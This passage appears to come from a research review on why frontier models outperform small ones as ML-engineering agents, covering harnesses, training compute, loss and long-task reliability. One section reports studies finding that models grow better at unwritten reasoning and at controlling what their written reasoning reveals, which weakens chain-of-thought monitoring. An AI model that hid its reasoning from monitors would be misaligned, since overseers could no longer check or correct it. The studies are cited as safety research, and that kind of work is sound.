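Some of the apparent harness effect may come from post-training. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on Claude's runs in a different harness, the model's share of valid submissions in MLE-Agent fell from 71% to 18%. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 Codex Max mainly inside Codex, its poor score in OpenCode could have a similar cause.

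### Different models in the same harness

In each of these tests, the largest difference between models in one harness is bigger than the difference between two harnesses for one model:

| Test | One model, two harnesses | Difference | One harness, two models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | GPT-4o: 0.8 in MLAB, 8.7 in AIDE | 7.9 | AIDE: 3.0 for Llama 3.1 405B, 16.9 for o1-preview | 13.9 |
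| MLE-bench, 22 easiest | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 25.8 in AIDE, 43.9 in MLE-STAR | 18.1 | MLE-STAR: 43.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 63.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.7 |
| PostTrainBench | GLM-4.7: 7.5 in OpenCode, 21.6 in a custom harness | 14.1 | Claude Code: 7.4 for Qwen3 Max, 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.5 |
| MLE-Dojo | Qwen3-14B: 9.6 in MLE-Agent, 37.7 in AIDE | 28.1 | MLE-Agent: 9.6 for Qwen3-14B, 54.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.5 |

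This comparison is loose because the differences depend on which models and harnesses the researchers happened to try. Testing a wider range of models would increase the right-hand differences, and testing a wider range of harnesses would increase the left-hand ones.

*MLIPilot* (Osaro, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same agent software and a budget of ten training runs each to improve a program that predicts the forces between atoms. GPT-5.5 did best on both data sets. The open-weight Mistral-24B beat GPT-4.1 on the first and lost to it on the second, and Qwen3-32B came last on both. On the first data set, GPT-5.5 switched to a different type of predictor and a different measure of error, while Mistral mostly made the predictor bigger and trained it for longer. Mistral's best run took 4.9 hours and GPT-5.5's took 38 minutes, so the same number of runs could involve very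 different amounts of computing.

### More hours, more tokens, more attempts

Extra time helps only if the agent uses it. On PostTrainBench, agents reach about 10 to 12 points after one hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before ten hours. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o in AIDE went from 8.7% with 24 hours to 11.8% with 100. It did no worse without a graphics processor, and when it had two, the researchers found no sign that it tried to use the second.

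Longer runs can even lower the score. When Zhou and colleagues gave a specially trained Qwen3-30B-A3B more turns, it improved up to 30 turns and then got worse. The record of the run had become too long for the model to process at once, and the agent often got stuck repeating itself after the harness deleted old messages. More reasoning can also lower the score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 at medium reasoning effort and 17.2 at high effort, which used almost twice as many tokens. Rank and colleagues think the harness had to compress the record too often. GPT-5.3 Codex, however, gained four points from high effort, using 2.8 times as many tokens.

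Repeated attempts have a larger and more consistent effect. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o with six attempts per competition won medals in 17.0% of competitions, about the same as o1-preview with one attempt (16.9%). If a model makes n attempts at a competition and c of them succeed, the estimate of pass@k is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts chosen at random are all failures. The researchers average the result over all 75 competitions.

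A weaker model can catch up with a stronger one by making more attempts. Suppose the weaker model has a 50% chance of a medal in 13 of the 75 competitions and no chance in the other 62. With one attempt at each, it wins 6.5 medals on average, or 8.7%. With six attempts at each, its chance in each of the 13 rises to 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%, so it wins 12.8 medals on average, or 17.1%. That is about as many as a stronger model that wins 12.7 medals with one attempt at each. But the weaker model can't win more than 13 medals however many attempts it makes, because it has no chance in the other 62 competitions.

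If GPT-4o had had an 8.7% chance of a medal in every competition, six attempts would have raised its medal rate to about 42%. It reached only 17.0%, so its successes must have been concentrated in a minority of competitions. o1-preview's medal rate also roughly doubled with six attempts, so GPT-4o caught up with o1-preview's single-attempt rate only because it had a bigger budget.

Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. In the 100-hour runs, GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fell because AIDE picked the wrong solution as its best.

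### How much of the gap is left

MLE-Dojo gives a rough idea of how much the agent software can affect the gap between a frontier model and a small one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model from 2025, leads Qwen3-14B by 44.5 points when both use MLE-Agent. The lead shrinks to 16.4 points when Qwen uses AIDE and Sonnet still uses MLE-Agent. Zhou and colleagues didn't run Sonnet in AIDE, where it might also have scored higher, so the gap could be larger if both models used AIDE.

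AutoTrainess gave both its models the same help, and half the gap between them remained. Yu and colleagues also tried smaller models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but found their performance "subpar" and published no scores for them. There is little evidence that better procedures are enough for models of that size on PostTrainBench.

Weaker pre-training may have caused even the part of the gap that a harness closes. AutoTrainess provides recipes from human engineers, TrainExplorer provides research papers, and MLE-STAR provides web searches. Better pre-training may already give a model much of this information, in which case the harness is making up for its absence in a model with weaker pre-training. When models share a harness and have equal budgets, the remaining gap comes from the models themselves, but it combines the effects of pre-training and post-training.

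## How much training compute explains

Training compute is the easiest difference between frontier and smaller models to quantify. On a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it seems to explain most of the gap in scores between the best model of 2023 and the best of early 2025. It probably explains less of the gap on research-engineering tasks, because some of the biggest improvements in agents came with almost no change in pre-training. The estimate for the multiple-choice test also depends on compute figures that look too high.

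### From compute to prediction error

Pre-training reduces a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The model's loss on a text, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the text's tokens.

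In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how loss falls as a model gets more parameters and more text. Their formula, known as the Chinchilla law after a model they trained, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little text. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs.

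Returns diminish quickly under this law. If α and β are both 0.3, close to the original estimates, a developer with ten times the compute could train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as many tokens, and both error terms would shrink by about 29%. The next tenfold increase would cut the remainder of each by another 29%. The developer of a small model can keep adding text, but that shrinks only the third term.

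The law describes one training recipe at a time, so its constants change with better data or a better architecture, such as Kimi K3's. It also covers only pre-training, although newer joint laws add RL as a second input.

### From prediction error to task scores

Task scores don't move in proportion to loss. The loss is an average over every token, so it can fall because a model has got better at predicting either brackets and variable names or the few tokens that decide whether a program works.

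Some abilities also appear late in pre-training. Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on 12 data sets and found that loss predicts performance regardless of model size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, however, the models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of those tasks. While loss was above that threshold, further pre-training improved other skills but not performance on these tasks.

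Small improvements in per-step reliability have a larger effect on long tasks. An agent that must get 50 steps in a row right finishes 36% of its attempts if it gets each step right 98% of the time, and 61% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. The effect is weaker in practice because agents can notice and fix their mistakes, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when its trained model failed to load. Near the top of a benchmark's scale, however, even a large drop in loss can add almost nothing to the score.

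### What 809 models show

The most detailed attempt to divide up the credit comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing gets zero, and then fitted this equation:

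ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score y, which stops the formula from predicting scores above 100%. On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is training compute. The remaining terms stand for three kinds of efficiency:

- δ depends on when the model came out, and captures progress that the whole field shares.
- ν depends on the developer. This is the "secret sauce", which could be better data, better engineering or a stronger model to learn from.
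- ε is whatever is left over for the individual model, including its fine-tuning.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scores 40% has odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 2.2 gives odds of 1.47, or a score of about 59%. The same tenfold increase takes a model from 5% to about 10%, or from 80% to about 90%. The standard error of the estimate is 0.19, so the model that starts at 40% could plausibly end up anywhere from 50% to 68%.

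The equation can also express efficiency gains in terms of compute. Shared progress raised the log-odds by 0.69 between the first and last thirds of the period. Since 10^(0.69 / 0.79) is about 7.5, a developer in the last third could get the same score with about 7.5 times less compute. Nearly all of this gain had occurred by the middle third.

Developers differ widely in how much they get out of their training compute. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 60 times as much. The regression coefficients for OpenAI and Anthropic imply roughly 10 and 9 times as much, only slightly more than the 7 times for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. But the standard errors for OpenAI and Anthropic are almost as large as the coefficients, because the data include few of their models. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether either company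 has an advantage over Qwen, or even over small developers.

### Why compute explains both 32% and 88%

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores. Individual model effects account for 47%, and developer effects for most of the remaining fifth. To get these shares, Mertens and colleagues added the factors to the equation in every possible order and averaged what each one contributed. In the earlier invented example, where better pre-training adds 5 points or 20 depending on the order, its average contribution is 12.5. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but better pre-training would not necessarily add 12.5 points in any actual case.

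For the top-scoring model of each period, the share due to compute is much higher. It was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last, which is where the paper's headline figure of 80–90% comes from. The change between these two models breaks down as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
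| Developer effects | +0.3 |
| Model effects | −1.3 |
| Total (score from 30.2% to 84.6%) | +2.5 |

By this estimate, compute is more than enough to explain the whole improvement, since a typical OpenAI model with that much compute would have done better than GPT-4.5.

Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. The two top models differ almost 5,000-fold in training compute, which outweighs every other difference between them. Most pairs of models in the data are much closer in compute. Of the models, 770 are versions of 211 base models, often fine-tuned in different ways by outside developers. Two versions of the same base model have nearly the same training compute, so compute can't explain why one scores higher. Even among the major developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, after adjusting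 for the developer and the date.

A comparison between a frontier model and a small one falls between these two cases. The compute gap is usually large, which favours the higher figure. But the small models people consider for research engineering are the most efficient available, and the model and developer effects matter most for efficiency.

### Problems with the compute figures

The frontier result relies heavily on GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI has never published a parameter or token count. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of 10^27.6 operations and acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. If the true number were ten times lower, compute would account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points at the same slope, and GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5.

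The researchers repeated the analysis without the outside estimates and again found that compute was the largest factor at the frontier. The top model in that version, DeepSeek V3, scored 73.2% and has a compute figure of 10^25.8, which looks about 18 times too high. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D formula gives 10^25.8 with total parameters but 10^24.5 with active parameters. With the lower figure, DeepSeek V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Based on the regression's slope, compute would then account for about a quarter of the difference between their scores, instead of about four-fifths. A quarter is only a rough figure, because correcting every mixture of experts in the data would change the slope too, but the high share for compute is clearly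 not robust.

Additional compute raises scores less for large models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the larger half of the major developers' models, the coefficient fell from 0.79 to 0.47. With the lower coefficient, a tenfold increase in compute raises a score of 40% to about 52%, rather than 59%. Compute would then explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, or roughly two-thirds.

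The compute figures for small models are flawed in a different way, because they can leave out the training of larger models that the small ones were made from. Between January 2023 and the end of the data, the compute that a major developer needed for a score of 15% fell by a factor of 50. The later of the two models in this comparison is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by pruning a finished 15-billion-parameter model and distilling from it. Minitron's compute figure excludes the training of that larger model. Much of the apparent efficiency of small models may depend on large pre-training runs in this way.

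### From MMLU-Pro to research engineering

Suppose the compute figures were all correct. There would still be several reasons to expect a smaller share on research-engineering tasks.

MMLU-Pro mostly tests what a model knows and how well it reasons about a question in one go, and pre-training supplies most of the knowledge. Research engineering also requires an agent to use tools for hours, recover from errors and stop at the right time, and developers teach these habits mainly in later training. Mertens and colleagues found a hint of this when they repeated their analysis on hard competition mathematics. Compute was still the largest factor for the top models, at about three-quarters, but the efficiency gap between a developer's best and worst models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers trained specifically for mathematics, which developers can also do for research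 engineering.

The data also end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem in writing before answering. The researchers had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they added ten reasoning models anyway, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found gains that the regression misses. On three of its four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models.

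Finally, compute combines the number of parameters with the number of tokens. A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little text can have the same compute c, and the regression treats them as equal. So even a perfect estimate of β would not show whether a small model could catch up by training for longer.

### Similar pre-training, different abilities

Developers' loss figures allow a more direct test because they measure how good a model was at prediction before post-training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both were contributing to a debate about whether companies should agree to limit loss for safety reasons, and Kaplan argued that loss alone is a poor limit.

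Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by no more than about 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5, which had no comparable reasoning training, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. In this comparison, large-scale RL and longer reasoning added more than twice as much capability as OpenAI's biggest pre-training run at the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their capability scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

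Pre-training may still have been worthwhile. GPT-4.5 gained its 10 points without any of the techniques behind o3, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it would have scored with them. If the same RL had added 22 points to GPT-4.5, it would have reached 159, ahead of o3. The gain could have been larger if RL improves a model more when its pre-training is better.

The capability index covers many kinds of task, but the Kaggle tests by Chan and colleagues allow a similar comparison for research engineering alone. In those tests, o1-preview, an early version of o1, won medals about twice as often as GPT-4o when both used the AIDE harness. If o1-preview's base model was about as good at prediction as o1's, post-training and longer reasoning produced that improvement without any gain from pre-training. However, base models with similar losses can still differ, and OpenAI may have given o1 some extra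 mid-training.

### Half of the progress at a fixed loss

The comparisons between OpenAI's models involve only a handful of cases. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of their base models directly on web text, code and other material published after their training data ended, adjusted for differences in how the models divide text into tokens, and fitted a linear regression to predict the capability score from the loss and the release date.

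The best open-weight models improve by 13.3 points a year. At a fixed loss, the score rises by 6.9 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, 95% interval 35–75%) came without any improvement in loss. The other half came with lower loss, and extra compute explains at most that half, because better data and architecture also reduce loss.

Those shares concern progress over time. If a large and a small model are released on the same day, release date explains none of the gap between them, so the fitted line attributes the entire expected gap to loss. The line accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. This is the best evidence here that pre-training matters a lot for the gap between large and small models, at least among open ones. However, developers may also give their larger models more RL, and the line would attribute the effect of that RL to pre-training. The scores again measure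 general capability, so the share could be different for research engineering.

### New pre-training runs in 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a much more favourable view of pre-training than Kaplan. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Even with a base model hardly better than GPT-4's at predicting code, GPT-5.2 was among the best agents at training small models. It was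 well ahead of every open-weight agent in the March results on PostTrainBench, though part of that lead may have come from the harness.

The pause ended in early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured these losses on unpublished code from its own codebase, which is closer to research engineering than ordinary web text is.

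overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. These losses correspond to giving the correct next token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47%. As the example of the 50-step task suggests, modest changes per token can add up over a long piece of work.

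Some of the change could be an artefact, partly because OpenAI's test set is small. OpenAI has also used a new tokenizer since GPT-4o, which could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o if the published figures don't correct for it. Recent models also train on more code, so they would do better on a test made of code even if they were no better at anything else. This last problem seems minor, because Ivanov found that open models rank similarly on code, web text and mixed material.

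A falling loss doesn't by itself show that training compute rose. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute instead. Without that, nobody outside the company can say how much of the fall came from bigger runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch statement for its September 2026 flagship, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but doesn't specify how much each contributed.

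Anthropic has been more specific about compute. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is at most a fortieth of the outside estimate for GPT-4.5, a weaker model from early 2025. Either the estimate for GPT-4.5 is far too high, or Anthropic's methods have become far more efficient, or both. Either way, raw compute is a poor guide to which of these models is better.

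A Claude model just under Anthropic's limit would have used about 30 times as much compute as Kimi K2's pre-training. The MMLU-Pro regression predicts that a 30-fold increase in compute would raise a score of 40% to about 68%, or to about 57% with the lower slope for large models. These gains of about 28 and 17 points are substantial, but much smaller than the 92-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking on RE-Bench. Because the two tests have different scales, the comparison can't show what percentage of the RE-Bench gap compute explains, but it does make it unlikely that compute alone produced the gap.

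### Reasoning without written steps

Better pre-training may help agents in a way that these overall scores don't isolate. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models reason when they can't write down intermediate steps. They found that models with lower pre-training loss do this better, and that some architecture changes also help. RL and training on model-written data instead made models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. The study was motivated by safety, because people can't check reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

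draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and also found a strong correlation between the loss of a base model and the unwritten reasoning of the finished model. This makes unwritten reasoning one of the few abilities that researchers have tied to pre-training in particular.

It could matter for research engineering because an agent makes many small judgements that it never writes out, such as which line of an error message is important or whether a training curve looks wrong. An agent that gets more of these right at first sight would need fewer tokens and make fewer mistakes over ten hours. This is plausible, but neither study tested it on research-engineering tasks.

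Training compute depends on a model's architecture as well as its parameter and token counts. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes each token through the same layers several times. Looping lets a model do more unwritten reasoning without adding parameters. It also makes the usual compute estimate of 6 × N × D, where N is parameters and D is training tokens, too low, because every extra pass uses the same parameters again. If the report is right, an outsider who knew GPT-6 Astra's parameter and token counts would still underestimate its training compute.

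## What a larger model adds

Larger models remember more rare facts, and newer small models are no better at this than older ones of the same size. They also make fewer mistakes in long tasks, but written reasoning and targeted training can matter more there than size. In machine-learning engineering, extra training took one 35-billion-parameter agent about halfway to the score of a trillion-parameter model.

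### Storing rare knowledge

A research agent sometimes needs an obscure detail, such as which version of a library broke a function, or which setting fixed a training failure described in only one forum post. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites experiments that put a model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 4-billion-parameter model can hold 1 to 2 gigabytes of facts, and Kimi K3 can hold about 700 to 1,400 gigabytes. Even if both models train on the same text, the smaller one will lose more of it, starting with the facts that appear least often.

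Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, with the hardest asking about facts such as the research area of a computer scientist with few citations. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Release date made no significant difference at a given size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, ability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, by one estimate. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a general skill into fewer parameters, but a model has to store a fact like a museum's founding year because it can't be worked out from other facts.

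Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, ran a test closer to research. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers against publication databases. For the 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation. In the middle of the range, ten times the parameters adds about 0.22 to the quality of the references, while ten times the literature adds only about 0.08. A small model therefore needs a far more popular topic to do as well as a large one.

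Neither test covers machine-learning engineering. Li left out machine-learning researchers because their work is so common in training data that it would have inflated the scores. Small models have probably learned the standard methods for the same reason, so a large model's advantage is likely to be in unusual problems. An agent can also search the web for what the model hasn't learned, but searching takes extra steps and only helps if the model detects that it is missing something.

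### The arithmetic of long tasks

The second argument for size is about reliability, as in the earlier example of the 50-step task. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing n steps is then

P(success) = pⁿ

With 99% reliability, an agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. With 99.9% it completes them about 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the length H of the task that a model finishes with probability s:

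H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues therefore think that bigger models could be worth their cost even when short tests suggest diminishing returns.

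Both assumptions are doubtful. If errors cluster in certain tasks, the formula underestimates the success rate. An agent that makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten, and gets 90% of the steps right on the tenth, has an average per-step reliability of 99%. It finishes about 90% of 100-step tasks, while the formula predicts 37%. If one error makes the next more likely, the formula can overestimate the success rate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster on long tasks than independent errors would predict, which suggests that the second effect is often stronger.

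The ability to recover from errors matters even more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r and fails permanently with probability b. With q = 1% and b = 5%, an agent that never recovers has a clean run after 100 steps 37% of the time, as before. If r is 50%, the figure rises to about 90%, the same as cutting the error rate tenfold without recovery.

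*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that current agents seldom recover from their first mistake and rarely notice it. It also reports that a small, cheap model can learn to locate that mistake, so spotting errors may not require a frontier model. Research engineering probably allows more recovery than most long tasks because a crashed program prints an error message, though some mistakes, such as leaking test data into the training set, don't produce one.

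### Long execution across model sizes

To isolate reliability, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model gets a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models almost always got the first turn right. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, but even Qwen3-32B had made a mistake in over half its runs by turn 15.

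The models' own mistakes caused part of the decline. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at that turn when the record was error-free. Greater size had largely solved the problem of handling a long record, but large models still made more errors when the record contained earlier ones. Qwen3 models that had learned through RL to reason in writing didn't have this weakness at any size tested.

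Written reasoning also mattered more than size when models had to do many additions in a single turn. Without it, neither DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) nor Kimi K2 (a trillion) could reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. V3 and R1 share a base model, so post-training explains the difference between them.

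The task is artificial, since a research agent would write a two-line program to do the sums. The experiment is good evidence that larger models execute more reliably when everything else is supplied, but it doesn't measure how much that helps an agent with tools.

Later work finds a weaker effect of size. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.36 between the logarithm of an open model's size and its reliability per step, so size accounts for about 13% of the variation in reliability. Accuracy also fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still lists as an open question whether long-run reliability improves with scale.

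Training on long tasks can make a very small model reliable, at least in a narrow setting. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B initially chose the right action 36% of the time in 16-step tasks, even when all the earlier steps in its record were correct. SFT on tasks of that length raised this to 99.4%. Training on four-step tasks left accuracy on the later steps of 16-step tasks at only about 50%. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 99.4% in a fifth as many training steps, but the models' generations and training methods also differed, so the paper doesn't attribute the faster learning to size.

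### Comparing sizes on agent tasks

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 16 open models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, over 16,542 runs. Its 30 tasks involve simple tools and a made-up database, and have six levels of difficulty. The easiest level needs no tools, and the hardest requires the agent to respect a set of constraints over 8 to 12 tool calls. Overall, GPT-5 and the best open model, Gemma 4 26B, each passed about 60% of their runs. On the hardest level, GPT-5 passed 10% and Gemma passed none.

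The apparent frontier advantage in long planning is weak evidence that size matters. Ministral 3 8B passed 16% of its runs on the hardest level, more than GPT-5, while the larger Ministral 3 14B passed 4%. The level has only five tasks, so a model that can do only one of them would score 20%. Some failures also had little to do with ability. On one task Ministral 3 8B did the work but never submitted it, and an explicit instruction to submit raised its passes from zero out of five to five out of five. The same instruction didn't help any of the four other models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tried it on.

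*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, allows a much better comparison. Four of its six models had the same pre-training recipe, the same 22 trillion tokens and the same stages of mid-training. The 0.9B model had only 5 trillion tokens and the 375B model had 15 trillion in a different mix, so neither belongs in the comparison. Post-training varied even among the remaining models, since the two smallest of the four had RL before SFT and the other two had only SFT.

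| | 3.7B | 7B | 36B-A4B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions, without embeddings) | 3.8 | 6.9 | 36.2 | 32.2 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 3.8 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 32.2 |
| Pre-training compute (10²³ operations, from 6 × N × D) | 5.0 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 42 |
| MMLU-Pro, before post-training | 73.0 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics), before post-training | 88.2 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
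| SciCode (scientific programming), final model | 25.8 | 33.6 | 38.9 | 37.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), final model | 39.7 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 62.6 |

The 32B model scores 4 points higher than the 3.7B model in mathematics, 7 higher on MMLU-Pro and 23 higher on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works in a live command line over many turns. This fits the argument that size matters more in long tasks, although the 3.7B model's mathematics scores already left little room for improvement. RL is unlikely to explain the 32B model's lead, because only the smaller models were trained with it.

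The 36B-A4B model is the most informative of the four. It is a mixture of experts trained on the same batches of text as the 3.7B model, in the same order. Its pre-training took about a third less compute than the 7B model's, but it beat the 7B model by 14 points on Terminal-Bench and came within 4 points of the 32B model, which took seven times as much compute. So a model can gain a lot from extra stored parameters with hardly any extra computation. Some of the gain may come from the 36B-A4B model's new attention design, which the other three lack, and the team may not have run Terminal-Bench with identical settings for all four.

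### What counts as small

Mixtures of experts make "small" ambiguous. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) counts a model as small if it has at most 20 billion active parameters, because active parameters determine the computing and power needed for each token. By that definition, gpt-oss-120b is small. So is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 16 billion active parameters, although few people could fit its 552 billion total parameters on a home computer.

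Total parameter count is a better measure of a model's knowledge than active parameter count. Among the mixture-of-experts models that Li tested, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual accuracy, compared with 41% for active parameters. The K2-Horizon results suggest that total parameters matter for agent work too. A claim that a "small" model matches a frontier one should therefore include both parameter counts.

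We don't have either number for the small proprietary models, which may be larger than they seem. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 40.7% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 27.0% for Muse Glimmer 30B and 20.0% for Gemma 4 31B. All three usually guess rather than decline to answer, so more frequent guessing probably doesn't explain Luna's lead. If Li's relationship holds for proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Luna has considerably more than 30 billion total parameters. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, may not be small in total parameters either, which complicates the finding that small proprietary and small open models score alike at editing weights.

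### The case for a 35-billion-parameter agent

The strongest challenge to the importance of size is *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), by the Agents-A1 Team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The team argues that large models absorb knowledge and problem-solving habits into their parameters, but a smaller model can get similar results by taking more steps. It can look up facts, run code to check an idea, and use the result to decide what to do next. Ordinary web text rarely contains records of this kind of work, so the team generated them.

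Training started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, and had three stages:

1. SFT on about 100,000 examples, mostly long agent runs, with an average length of 45,000 tokens. They covered web research, coding, machine-learning competitions, science and general tool use.
2. Training of specialist models of the same size with SFT, RL or both, each for one domain.
3. Distillation of the specialists into one model. The model makes its own attempt at a task, and the specialist for that domain supplies the probabilities it would have given to likely next tokens. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the specialist's.

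The result, Agents-A1, beat two open models with a trillion or more parameters, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on several tests:

| Test | Agents-A1 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 (web research) | 56.4 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 42.3 |
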